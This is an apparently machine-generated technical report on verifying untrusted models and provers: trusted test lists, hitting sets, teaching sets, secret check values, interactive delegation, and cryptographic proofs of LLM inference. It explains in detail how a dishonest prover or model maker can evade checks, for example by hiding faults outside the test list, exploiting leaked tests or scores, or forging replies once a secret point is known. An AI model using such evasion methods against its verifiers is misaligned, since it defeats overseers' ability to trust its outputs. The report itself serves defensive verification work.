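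A model that has learned to predict human judgements could serve as such a circuit, and the provers in doubly-efficient debate already need something like it. But someone has to show that its predictions match people's judgements, and random comparisons will probably miss rare errors. A dishonest prover who can choose which contract to submit needs to find only one passage that the circuit approves and a person would reject.

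## A trusted list of test inputs

The simplest advice for checking a model is a list of inputs with their correct answers. The checker runs the model as a black box on every input in the list and rejects the model if any output differs from the listed answer. Someone the checker trusts has to choose the inputs and get the answers right, but only once, because the same list works for every model built for the task.

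Passing a list of a few thousand inputs proves that a network is right everywhere for some kinds of network, but for others even passing a billion tests proves very little. How much passing proves depends on how few inputs a wrong model can fail on, and on what the model's maker knew about the list.

### Networks that compute polynomials

Suppose each unit of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and squares it. The output is then a polynomial in the network's inputs, and each layer at most doubles the degree, so the output of a ten-layer network has degree at most 1,024. Suppose also that the specification is a polynomial of degree at most 1,024, and that all arithmetic is done in a finite field with at least 2,048 elements. If the network is wrong, the difference between its output and the specification is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 1,024. Such a polynomial is zero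 on at most half of all points, so a wrong network passes a test at a random point with probability at most 1/2.

If the network has 1,000 weights of eight bits each, there are 2^8000 possible networks with this architecture. Suppose we draw 8,001 test points at random. Each wrong network passes all the tests with probability at most 2^(−8001), so the expected number of wrong networks that pass is at most 2^8000·2^(−8001) = 1/2. There must therefore be some draw for which no wrong network passes. With those points and their correct answers as advice, the checker accepts a network of this architecture exactly when the network meets the specification on every input.

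In general, log2(number of networks) + 1 points are enough, however many inputs there are. A larger field reduces the number further. If the field has a million times as many elements as the degree, about 400 points are enough instead of 8,001. The field can also be infinite. Atserias and Tzameret (2024), in *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, state the bound for points with coordinates in any finite subset of a field, so the test inputs could be whole numbers from 0 to 2,047. The arithmetic must still be exact, because a network that rounds its intermediate results no longer computes a polynomial.

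A set of points is a *hitting set* for a class of polynomials if every nonzero polynomial in the class is nonzero on at least one of the points. Joos Heintz and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1980 that small arithmetic circuits, which are built from additions and multiplications, have hitting sets of polynomial size. A proof that counts the circuits does not work because they may contain arbitrary real or complex constants, which makes their number infinite. According to *A PSPACE Construction of a Hitting Set* (2017), their proof instead uses a theorem that the polynomials these circuits compute form a set of polynomial dimension. Roughly speaking, each well-chosen point reduces the dimension by one.

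A deterministic black-box check still needs such a list even if it chooses each test based on earlier answers. *Shallow Circuits with High-Powered Inputs* (2010) explains why. When the check runs on the zero polynomial, it queries some set of points. A nonzero polynomial that vanished on all of them would give the same answers and get the same verdict, so for the check to be correct, those points must form a hitting set.

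If the checker can draw random points after the network is fixed, 20 are enough to reduce the chance of missing a fault to less than one in a million. The longer list has the advantage that it can be public, because even a maker who knows all 8,001 points cannot build a wrong network of this architecture that passes.

### Finding a good list

Like the random strings in Adleman's proof, good lists are common but hard to recognise. A random list of 8,020 points has a probability of at most 2^(−20) of not being good, but the obvious way to confirm that a particular list is good is to check it against all 2^8000 networks. *A PSPACE Construction of a Hitting Set* describes this certification as the main difficulty and shows how to construct a hitting set using polynomial memory.

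Atserias and Tzameret determined how hard the search is by showing that bad lists can be compressed. Suppose a nonzero polynomial P in n variables vanishes on every point of a list, and let a be a point where P is not zero. To describe a point c from the list, we replace the coordinates of a with those of c, one at a time. P is nonzero at the start and zero at the end, so it first becomes zero at some step k. With the other coordinates held fixed, P is a nonzero polynomial in the k-th coordinate. If its degree is at most d, then c's k-th coordinate is one of at most d roots. If each coordinate has many more than d·n possible values, recording k and the number of the root takes less space than recording the coordinate itself. On a long list, the total space saved is greater than the space needed to describe P and a.

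Any list that this code cannot produce is therefore a hitting set. Finding one is a case of *range avoidance*, the problem of finding a string that is never output by a given circuit with more output bits than input bits. Atserias and Tzameret prove that constructing small hitting sets is complete for this kind of problem, so a fast method for constructing them would solve all the others.

A program that prints a hitting set would also yield lower bounds on circuits. *Subexponential Size Hitting Sets for Bounded Depth Multilinear Formulas* (2014) gives the argument, which it credits to Heintz and Schnorr and to Manindra Agrawal. A polynomial in n variables with degree at most one in each has 2^n coefficients. Requiring it to vanish at a given point imposes one linear equation on those coefficients. If the hitting set has fewer than 2^n points, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so some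 nonzero polynomial vanishes on the whole set. By the definition of a hitting set, no circuit in the class computes that polynomial. The program therefore leads to an explicit polynomial that small circuits cannot compute, and theorists have sought such polynomials for decades.

### A single wrong answer

Boolean circuits are much harder to test. A correct circuit for a function on n bits can be made wrong on any one input z, and no other, by adding about 2n gates that compare the input with z and reverse the output if they match. The altered circuit passes every test on a list that omits z, so a list that works for all circuits of this slightly larger size must contain all 2^n inputs. The counting argument fails because the altered circuit passes a random test with probability 1 − 2^(−n) instead of 1/2.

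Random or adaptive tests cannot solve the problem. Suppose z is chosen at random. Until the checker queries z, it receives only correct answers, so it sends the same queries it would send to a correct circuit. With q queries, it finds the error with probability at most q/2^n. For 64-bit inputs, a billion queries find the error with probability of about 5 in 100 billion.

An ordinary neural network needs only one extra unit to recognise z. The unit counts the positions in which the input agrees with z, subtracts n − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, as units in many networks do. It outputs 1 on z and 0 on every other string of n bits, and the next layer can use this output to change the network's answer on z.

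A network of squaring units can also be wrong on just one string of zeros and ones. But unlike a Boolean circuit, it accepts other field points as inputs, and when the checker queries it at those points, the error shows up at least half the time.

### What the maker knows about the tests

The checker can instead test a weaker global claim, such as that the model errs on at most 1 per cent of the inputs it receives in use. It draws test inputs from the same distribution and keeps them secret until the model is fixed. A model with an error rate above 1 per cent passes all m tests with probability less than 0.99^m, which is below 5 per cent for m = 299. The number of tests needed does not depend on the model's size.

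The listed answers have to be right as well. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, a perfect model has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 299 tests.

A maker who sees the test inputs first can store their answers, or hide a fault where the list has no tests. If the list has 1,000 inputs, a randomly chosen region containing 1 per cent of all inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding the whole list. By trying tens of thousands of regions, the maker will probably find one with no test inputs, and can then make the model wrong throughout that region.

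A public list has to work for all models at once. An architecture with 10^9 eight-bit weights has 2^(8·10^9) possible models. By the union bound, the probability that a random list of m inputs fails to catch at least one model with an error rate above 1 per cent is at most 2^(8·10^9)·0.99^m. This bound is below 5 per cent when m is about 5.5·10^11, or 69 tests for every bit of the weights. Writing that many tests at one per second would take a person more than 17,000 years.

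The same calculation appears in learning theory. Aaronson's *The Learnability of Quantum States* cites a 1989 result by Anselm Blumer and colleagues that a hypothesis from a finite class will probably agree with most future examples if it agrees with enough random ones. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. A training set is a list of this kind, since the model is chosen after the set's contents are known. If a test set leaks into the training data, a good result on it is therefore no better evidence than a good result on the rest of the training set. A developer who collects training text from the web may include a benchmark's questions and answers without noticing.

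Information can also leak through test results. Suppose a maker submits up to 1,000 models, revising after each failure, and learns only whether each model passed. Every reply before the first success is "fail", so the maker's method determines the whole sequence of submissions in advance. The union bound then covers 1,000 models, and 986 hidden tests are enough. If the checker also reports how many of the m tests each model failed, there are m + 1 possible replies to each submission, and the last submission may depend on the 999 replies before it. The union bound must then cover about (m+1)^999 possible models, which requires about 1.4 million tests.

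| What the maker has learned before the last submission | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the list | 299 |
| That 999 earlier models failed | 986 |
| The exact scores of 999 earlier models | About 1.4 million |
| The whole list, for a model with 10^9 eight-bit weights | About 5.5·10^11 |

All four numbers are for an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, and a model passes only if it makes no mistakes on the list. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer tests would be enough for an honest maker who ignores the scores. But a checker seldom knows how a maker has used the scores, so the safest policy is to draw new tests for each model.

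### Lists that every small circuit fails

A public list can be much shorter if it only has to expose circuits that are too small for the task. Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* proves that every language has such lists, called *anti-checkers*. A circuit's size here is the number of bits in its description. Let C be the size of the smallest correct circuit for inputs of length n, and let s be at most C/(27n). For large enough n, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least one sixth of the answers wrong.

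The proof treats testing as a game in which one player chooses a circuit of size s and the other chooses an input. The second player wins if the circuit is wrong on that input. Both may choose at random. John von Neumann's min-max theorem implies that neither player loses anything by announcing their probabilities first.

Suppose the first player had a random choice of circuits that was right on every input with probability clearly above 1/2. Then, by Adleman's argument, the majority vote of a number of these circuits proportional to n would be right on all 2^n inputs. Together they would form a correct circuit smaller than C, which is impossible. So the first player has no such strategy, and by von Neumann's theorem, the second player has a distribution of inputs on which every circuit of size s is wrong nearly half the time. Since there are only about 2^s circuits, the union bound shows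 that for some draw of 9s inputs from this distribution, every circuit is wrong on at least one sixth of the inputs.

A checker does not have to use the whole list. If it picks 17 entries at random after receiving a circuit of size s, it will find an error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The list can be public because a circuit of s bits is too small to store 9s unrelated answers. Lipton and Young point out that a larger circuit, with on the order of s·n bits, can be right on the whole list, for example by storing it as a table. The smallest correct circuit may be far larger than that, so passing every test on the list does not show that a circuit is correct.

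These lists are also hard to obtain. For an NP-complete language, Lipton and Young place the problem of computing hard inputs in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Proving that every circuit of size s errs on some input in a given list would also prove that the language has no circuits of that size, and nobody can prove this for SAT even when s = n^3.

### Teaching sets

Knowing what kind of model is under test can help more than knowing its size. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever the applicant's income reaches some threshold, and the correct threshold is 30,000. If incomes are whole numbers, two tests are enough to check that the model rejects 29,999 and approves 30,000. Learning theorists call such a list a *teaching set*, meaning a set of inputs with answers that fit exactly one function in a given class. Passing both tests doesn't show that a model outside the class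 is correct, since it might also reject every applicant born in May.

Some functions have no short teaching set even in a simple class. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (Aaronson and Drucker, 2010) gives the example of a class containing the zero function, which is 0 on all n-bit inputs, and the 2^n *point functions*, each of which is 1 on a single input. A point function has a teaching set with one entry, the input on which it is 1. The zero function needs all 2^n inputs, because leaving one out fails to rule out the point function that is 1 there and agrees with the zero function everywhere else.

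However, every finite class S contains some function with a short teaching set. To find one, we can pick an input on which two members of S disagree, keep only the functions that give the less common answer, and repeat with those that remain. Each step keeps at most half of the functions, so after at most log2|S| steps only one is left, and the inputs used form a teaching set for it. We can't choose in advance which function is left.

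Aaronson and Drucker found a way to use these functions to pin down any other. In their example, take three different point functions and let them vote. On each input, at most one of them outputs 1, so the majority is always 0, and the three together compute the zero function exactly. Each has a teaching set with one entry. Their *majority-certificates lemma* says that something similar is always possible: any function f in S is the majority vote of on the order of n functions in S, each with a teaching set whose size is on the order of log|S|. (They call each teaching set a certificate. In the terminology used here it is advice, because it depends on f and S and not on the system that someone submits.)

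The proof combines the game with the halving procedure. One player picks a short teaching set for some function g in S, the other picks an input x, and the first player wins if g(x) = f(x). If the second player announces a distribution of inputs, the first player can draw random inputs from it and list them with f's answers. About 6.6·log2|S| inputs are enough to eliminate every function that differs from f with probability above 1/10. The halving procedure then narrows the remaining functions to a single g, which agrees with f with probability at least 9/10. By the min-max theorem, the first player has a distribution over teaching sets that wins with probability at least 9/10 on every input. Applying Adleman's argument again shows that some collection of O(n) teaching sets gives a majority vote that is right on all 2^n inputs.

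For networks with 1,000 eight-bit weights that give yes/no answers on 100-bit inputs, the proof requires 217 networks, each with a list of about 61,000 tests. A stranger may supply the networks. If each one passes its list, their majority vote is right on all 2^100 inputs, although each network may be wrong on some of them. This is consistent with the bound for a single wrong answer, because the checker has asked for 217 particular functions that are easy to recognise, rather than verified a network of the stranger's choosing. The checker also has to know that each network has only 1,000 weights, because a larger network behind a remote interface could pass its list and still be wrong elsewhere.

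This method is wasteful for such networks, because whoever prepares the 13 million trusted tests could instead send the 8,000 trusted bits that encode the weights of a correct network. The method becomes useful when the help cannot be written as a short string.

### Trusted tests for untrusted quantum advice

A quantum state can provide this kind of help. The number of parameters needed to describe an arbitrary state of q qubits, the memory units of a quantum computer, grows exponentially with q. A measurement extracts only a little of this information and usually changes the state. BQP/qpoly is the class of languages that a quantum computer can decide in polynomial time when it receives, for each input length, a trusted state of polynomially many qubits. Nobody knows whether a classical advice string could always replace the state.

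Aaronson imagines a customer who buys a program, in the form of a quantum state, from a quantum software store. The program is supposed to compute some function on every input, but the customer does not trust the seller. Aaronson proved that for any distribution of inputs, there is a fixed list of polynomially many test inputs, and any state that works on the whole list also works on most inputs from the distribution. For a state of q qubits and an error rate of ε, the list has on the order of (q/ε)·log³(q/ε) entries. The guarantee holds even if the seller knows the list, because the theorem covers every state.

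The proof cannot count the states, because there are infinitely many, so it uses a limit on storage instead. Andris Ambainis and colleagues had proved that storing k bits so that any one of them can later be read with 90 per cent reliability takes at least about 0.53k qubits. A small number of qubits therefore cannot produce every pattern of answers on a large set of inputs. The *fat-shattering dimension*, from learning theory, measures this kind of flexibility and replaces the logarithm of the number of models.

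Testing the state may damage it, so a dishonest seller could supply one that passes every test but is ruined by the last. Aaronson prevents this by making the number of tests random. If the list has m entries, the checker picks a random number t between 1 and 3,888m. It then runs t tests, each on a randomly chosen entry, and outputs "don't know" if any answer is wrong. If all t answers are right, the checker uses the remaining state on the actual input. Whenever the state has become bad for some entry, the next test selects that entry with probability at least 1/m and, if it does, probably exposes the fault. A bad state is therefore unlikely to pass many tests, and a random stopping point will seldom fall in the few rounds when the state is bad. If the state has at least a 1/3 chance of passing all the tests, then after it passes, it answers each entry on the list correctly with probability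 at least 17/18.

This result covers most inputs, and Aaronson left open whether classical advice could verify a state for every input. A short list of tests cannot do so directly, because a bad state might fail on only one input. Aaronson and Drucker solved the problem with majority certificates, proving that BQP/qpoly equals YQP/poly. YQP is the quantum version of YP, and in YQP/poly the computer receives a trusted classical string and an untrusted quantum state, both depending only on the input length. The survey *Quantum Proofs* (2016) explains that a trusted state is therefore no more useful than an untrusted one accompanied by trusted classical advice.

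The lemma needs changes for quantum states. A state gives each input a probability of acceptance instead of a definite answer, so the trusted string lists test inputs with approximate probabilities, and an average replaces the majority vote. Because a measured frequency will never match a listed probability exactly, Aaronson and Drucker choose the lists so that any state close to the listed values on the tests is also close to the intended state on all inputs.

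The untrusted seller supplies many blocks, each with many copies of the required states. The checker picks a random block to use and tests all the blocks before it. For each tested block, it chooses one test at random, runs it on every copy, and compares the frequency of acceptance with the listed value. If all the frequencies are close enough, it runs the program on the actual input with a state from the chosen block. If many blocks are bad, the seller will probably fail a test, and if only a few are, the checker will probably use a good one. Quantum states in different blocks may be *entangled*, so that measuring one affects another. The proof allows for this by considering the state of each block after all earlier tests have passed.

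An earlier draft of their paper defined YQP with one copy of the state for the test and a separate copy for the computation. Aaronson and Drucker found that this does not work. Suppose a seller supplies a good state half the time and a useless one otherwise. The test passes about half the time, but even when it passes, the separate copy is still useless with probability 1/2. In the corrected definition, the computation uses what is left of the state after the test, so a successful test makes it more likely that this state is good.

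The trusted string is short, but the proof gives no efficient way to find it, because the min-max theorem shows only that suitable lists exist. Whoever prepares the lists must also know how the intended states behave on the test inputs. The customer has to trust this work completely, since a wrong probability in the list could make the checker reject good states or accept bad ones.

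## Check values computed in advance

A model that is wrong on a single input passes almost any list of tests, because its table of answers differs from the correct table in only one place. But the low-degree extensions of the two tables differ at almost every point. A checker can therefore store one value of the correct table's extension, at a random point it keeps secret. The checker can't work out any entry from that value alone, but it can use the value to catch a prover who lies about an entry.

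### A secret value for majority

The majority function on three bits outputs 1 if at least two of the bits are 1. Its low-degree extension is

M(a, b, c) = ab + bc + ca − 2abc,

with all arithmetic modulo 101. Before any question comes up, someone the checker trusts picks a random point r and computes M(r). Suppose r = (5, 7, 11). Then M(r) = 35 + 77 + 55 − 770 = −603, which is 3 modulo 101. The checker stores the numbers 5, 7, 11 and 3.

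Later the checker asks an untrusted prover for the majority of x = (1, 1, 0). The points x + t(r − x) = (1 + 4t, 1 + 6t, 11t) form a line that passes through x at t = 0 and through r at t = 1. Along this line, M is a polynomial of degree 3 in t:

h(t) = 1 + 10t − 86t² − 528t³.

The checker sends the line, and an honest prover returns h. The checker confirms that h(1) = −603, which matches the stored 3, and takes h(0) = 1 as the answer.

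So far a dishonest prover can cheat easily, because it knows the test is at t = 1. It could return 3t, which gives the false answer 0 but still equals 3 at t = 1. The checker therefore multiplies the direction r − x by a random nonzero number. With the factor 2, the line becomes (1 + 8t, 1 + 12t, 22t), and r now lies at t = 51, since 2·51 = 102 ≡ 1 (mod 101). The honest reply becomes 1 + 20t + 60t² + 18t³, which again equals 3 at t = 51. The prover sees only a line through x, and each of the other 100 points on it is equally likely to be r.

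A false reply g has g(0) = 0, whereas the honest polynomial has the value 1 at 0. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so the probability that r is one of these points is at most 3/100. A prover can reach this bound by adding 17(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) to the honest polynomial, which changes the value at 0 from 1 to 0 and leaves the values at 1, 2 and 3 unchanged.

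A larger field makes the error much smaller. For a function on 100 bits, the polynomial along a line has degree at most 100. In a field with about 2^40 elements, a false answer passes the check with probability less than one in ten billion. The checker stores 101 numbers of 40 bits each, or about 500 bytes, to check a table with 2^100 entries.

### Secret advice and public advice

The argument works for any table of bits, however hard the function is to compute. Raz used it in *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem* to prove that every language, including those no program can decide, has a one-round interactive proof if the verifier receives suitable quantum advice. The prover's reply reveals the bit, so the verifier can confirm a "no" as well as a "yes".

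Raz's advice is a quantum state that combines all points of the space with the extension's values at those points. For inputs of length n, it needs only on the order of n qubits. The verifier measures the state to obtain one random point and its value, and all communication after that is classical. In *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, Aaronson observes that the result makes no essential use of quantum mechanics. The verifier can instead receive a random point and its value as a classical string prepared beforehand. The advice is then a random sample from a distribution that depends only on the input length. The prover may know the distribution, and with it the whole truth table, but not the sample.

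Public advice cannot let a verifier check membership in every language, for the same reason that small circuits cannot compute every function. If the prover knows the advice, each advice string determines the set of inputs for which some prover can convince a given verifier, and there are far fewer strings of polynomial length than languages. This limit does not apply to secret advice drawn at random, because each truth table produces its own distribution over points and values, and there are far more distributions than strings. Adleman's argument cannot replace the distribution with one good string, because a fixed string is in effect public, and a prover who knows the point r can choose a false polynomial that has the right value there.

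The secret also has to influence the verifier's question. In a public-coin proof, the verifier may send only random bits that are unrelated to the advice. Aaronson notes that one-round public-coin proofs with random advice decide only the languages in NP/poly. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that, without advice, public coins are as good as private ones for one-round proofs, so the whole gap comes from the secret. The Complexity Zoo also records that PSPACE with random advice does not contain all languages, even though PSPACE contains every language with an ordinary interactive proof. A PSPACE machine would also have to compute the prover's answers, and a single sample doesn't contain the truth table needed to do so.

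Secret advice loses nearly all its power if the prover must send its message without receiving a question. Aaronson proves that if the advice has a bits and the message has w bits, then a·(w + 1) must be at least on the order of 2^n. With about w + 1 independent copies of the advice, the verifier can make its error on any fixed message smaller than 2^(−2w). It can then try all 2^w messages itself and no longer needs the prover, but an arbitrary table requires about 2^n bits of advice when there is no prover. For n = 100, either the advice or the message must therefore have at least about 2^50 bits, or some 140 terabytes. The argument fails when the verifier can send a question, because each copy of the advice leads to a different question and no single reply has to pass every test.

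### The price of the secret

Someone has to compute the stored value. The direct method adds one term for every input on which the function is 1, which is infeasible for most functions on 100 bits. For an undecidable language, no program can compute the value. The checker must also trust whoever computes it, because if that person reveals r to the prover, the prover can get any false claim accepted.

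The prover needs the extension's values along a whole line, and these can be much harder to compute than the function. For majority, they are easy to compute. The extension at r has the same formula as the probability that most of n coins land heads when coin i lands heads with probability r_i, and a program can compute this in about n² steps by adding one coin at a time. For a Boolean formula, however, the extension's value at the point whose coordinates are all 1/2 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. In a large enough field, a prover that could compute this value could also count the assignments. So a specification that is quick to evaluate on any one input may still require exponential work from the prover.

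Each secret point is also safe for only one question, so a thousand questions need a thousand secret points. Suppose the checker reuses r = (5, 7, 11) to ask about (0, 0, 0), and sends the direction (15, 21, 33). The prover already has the line through (1, 1, 0) with direction (8, 12, 22). The two lines meet only at r, so the prover can find r before it answers the second question and then give a false answer that passes the check.

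For most tasks that people give to large networks, nobody has a definition of the specification, let alone its truth table. But anyone who holds the weights has a complete description of the network, and a checker can apply the same method to polynomials that encode that description.

### Delegating a circuit layer by layer

Suppose a client wants an untrusted server to evaluate a large circuit and prove that the output is correct. Older interactive proofs need a prover that runs for more than polynomial time, even for easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a protocol, first published in 2008, in which the prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the verifier does far less work than it would take to evaluate the circuit.

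The gates are arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the inputs in the last layer. Let V_i(g) be the value of gate g in layer i. Let add_i(g, u, v) be 1 if g adds the values of gates u and v in the next layer, and 0 otherwise, and define mult_i in the same way for multiplication. Then V_i(g) is the sum, over all pairs u and v, of

add_i(g, u, v)·(V_(i+1)(u) + V_(i+1)(v)) + mult_i(g, u, v)·V_(i+1)(u)·V_(i+1)(v).

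All these functions have low-degree extensions, so g can also be a point in the field. The protocol starts from a claim about the output. At each layer, sum-check turns a claim about V_i at one point into claims about V_(i+1) at two random points. To avoid doubling the number of claims each time, the prover sends the polynomial for V_(i+1) along the line through the two points, and the verifier continues with a random point on that line. After the last layer, the only remaining claim is about the extension of the input, which the verifier can check itself.

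At each layer the verifier also needs the values of add_i and mult_i at one random point. The verifier can compute these values without writing the circuit out if the circuit is regular enough for a program with only logarithmic memory to print it. For an input of length n and a circuit of size S and depth d, the verifier's time is then n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. If the circuit has no pattern, the verifier would have to read all of it, which takes as long as running it.

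Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with preprocessing. The random points depend only on the verifier's coin flips, so the verifier can flip all its coins before it knows the input. It then reads the circuit once, computes the wiring values at the points it will need, and stores only these values and the coins. Their total length is polynomial in d and log S. Goldwasser and colleagues call this stored data advice, but in this report's terms it is a secret certificate, because it depends on the circuit. The verifier can use it for only one run, because the dialogue reveals the coins, and a prover who knows them in advance can cheat on any later input.

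### Weights as a long input

A trained transformer has a very regular layout, with the same kind of layer repeated dozens of times, but its weights have no pattern. A verifier can therefore treat the weights as part of the input to a regular circuit. This makes the input enormous, but the verifier uses it only at the end, when it needs the value of the input's extension at a random point. If something else supplies that value, the verifier's time is polynomial in d and log S, by a theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues.

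A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how one number can represent all the weights. Let the first output be 3 times the first input plus the second, and let the second output be 2 times the first input plus 5 times the second. For the inputs 4 and 7, the outputs are 19 and 43. Their extension in one variable is 19(1 − a) + 43a. The verifier picks a = 10, where the value is 259. The extensions of the weights and the inputs are

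W(a, b) = 3(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + 2a(1 − b) + 5ab and X(b) = 4 + 3b.

If the outputs are right, 259 is the sum of W(10, b)·X(b) for b = 0 and b = 1. The prover sends this product as a polynomial, 144b² + 171b − 28, and its values at 0 and 1 do add up to 259. The verifier then picks b = 6, where the polynomial has the value 6,182. It computes X(6) = 22 from the inputs, and if it knows that W(10, 6) = 281, it can confirm that 281·22 = 6,182. (In a real run, all these numbers would be modulo the size of the field.)

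The number 281 depends on all four weights. If the server secretly used 4 in place of the weight 5 and otherwise followed the protocol, its messages would lead to W(10, 6) = 221 and the last check would fail. For a network with 32 billion weights, the verifier still needs only one such number, but computing it means reading all 32 billion. The verifier can do this in advance for a secret point, but it must either read the weights again for each run or store many values at once.

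### Digests of the weights

In cryptography, a stored check value can be public and reusable. A *Merkle tree* hashes a long file in blocks, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one short string remains, the *root*. Like any good hash, the root is a *commitment*, or digest, that fixes the contents of the file. Someone who has only the root can verify any block, given that block and a few hashes from the tree.

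To prove the value of the weights' extension at a point, the prover first encodes the weights as a longer string, for example by using them as the coefficients of polynomials and evaluating each polynomial at twice as many points as it has coefficients. Two different such polynomials disagree at more than half of these points, so the encoding of a false set of weights differs from the true encoding in many places. The root commits the prover to the encoded string. After the verifier chooses the point, the prover repeatedly folds the string to half its length by combining entries with random coefficients, and a sum-check links the result to the claimed value. The verifier reads a random sample of entries from each stage.

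The verifier has no secret to protect because the point is chosen after the commitment. The digest depends on the network but not on the input, so it is a certificate. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute it. If the model is closed, users can check only that the provider keeps using the same network, and they have to trust an auditor to say which network that is.

| Stored in advance | Depends on | Secret? | Good for | Sound against |
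|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value of the specification's extension | The input length | Yes | One question | All provers |
| Wiring values for coins flipped in advance | The network | Yes | One run | All provers |
| A digest of the weights | The network | No | Many runs | Provers with limited computing power |

The savings in storage can be large. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client run Llama 2-70B while storing 179 MB, compared with the 140 GB it would need to run the model locally.

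### Proofs for language models

A proof of inference shows that a network with a particular digest produced a given output from a given input. *DiFR* (2025) lists the running times of two earlier systems. A general-purpose compiler from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. zkLLM, from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens would therefore need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. This estimate assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token, but a well-designed system can use one commitment to the weights for many proofs and cover a whole reply with one proof.

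*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using a single workstation graphics card. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The proof for the shorter sequence is 134.8 MiB, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. The prover gets the verifier's random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the stored proof later without interacting with the prover. Solberg bounds the soundness error of the underlying interactive proof by 2^(−103), which includes the contribution of a small computational puzzle that the prover has to solve.

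Putting a transformer into this form takes considerable work. Sum-check handles additions and multiplications, but a transformer also rounds numbers and computes exponentials. Sable replaces these steps with fixed tables and proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table. A 16,384-token sequence requires about 700 billion such lookups. The field has only about 2^31 elements, which makes arithmetic fast, but a sum larger than the field would look the same as a much smaller number, and a dishonest prover could substitute one for the other. Solberg therefore proves a bound on each intermediate quantity.

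Secrecy is a further problem for closed models. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He presents the system as a tool for auditors of open-weight models.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 graphics card, it processes windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24. The proof for each request is about 18.8 MB. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the window. The system's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. FlashProve's developers proved the soundness of the protocol in the proof assistant Lean. That proof does not cover the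 programs that run the protocol, which they checked with ordinary tests.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 compiler | LLaMA-2-7B | One token | 2,646 s | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | One forward pass | 803 s | *DiFR* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | Solberg |
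| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | A 1,024-token window | About 9 s on average in a batch of 24 | Solberg |

These figures come from different hardware, and the systems prove different statements. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

Published figures for small models are weak evidence about large ones. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds of proving and about half a second of verification for nanoGPT on a laptop, against 237 seconds of proving with the older system ezkl, but nanoGPT has only about 250,000 parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers through hashes of the values that pass between them, which lets many machines work in parallel. Its proofs are about 6.9 KB per layer for models up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports 2.04 seconds and a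 30 KB proof, but for a component with 16.8 million entries, not a complete model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of training, reports that the same test ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared the hardware.

In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* called systems for proving transformer inference early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary high-throughput serving. Based on Solberg's numbers for November, proofs now seem affordable for audits but still too expensive for routine use. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in his own serving engine. At public prices for graphics cards, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

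### Exact proofs of rounded arithmetic

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where each operation rounds its result. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two graphics cards running the same model may choose different next tokens, and every later token may then differ. An exact proof needs a function with only one correct output.

Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version whose every rounding step is fixed. This version performs worse than the original. On the WikiText-2 text collection, both versions of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The integer version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3 per cent higher. The two Qwen3 models lost less on benchmarks, scoring within 1.6 points of the original on the knowledge test MMLU and within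 1.7 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K. The proof covers only the integer version, so users benefit only if the provider serves that version.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, instead extend the layer-by-layer protocol to calculations in which both prover and verifier round their numbers. Their verifier accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small distance Δ_0 of the exact result, and very probably rejects any output more than a larger distance Δ away. It may accept or reject outputs between the two distances.

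Allowing a small error in each check is not safe on its own. In an exact sum-check, a false claim becomes true only if the verifier's random number is a zero of some polynomial. If the checks have a tolerance, a dishonest prover can instead shrink its error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Das and colleagues label the gates with points on the unit circle of the complex numbers, where they can bound how often a nonzero polynomial takes small values. Using a line to combine the two claims about a layer would introduce points off the circle, so they use a random combination that keeps every point on it. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output almost always leaves a detectable error at every later step. The number of extra digits that suffices grows about linearly with the depth of the circuit.

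Their protocol also works with private preprocessing, and each stored value is again used for only one run. For a language model, however, a close result may not be enough. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, an error within the allowed tolerance can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may be quite different.

### Checking a sample of the computation

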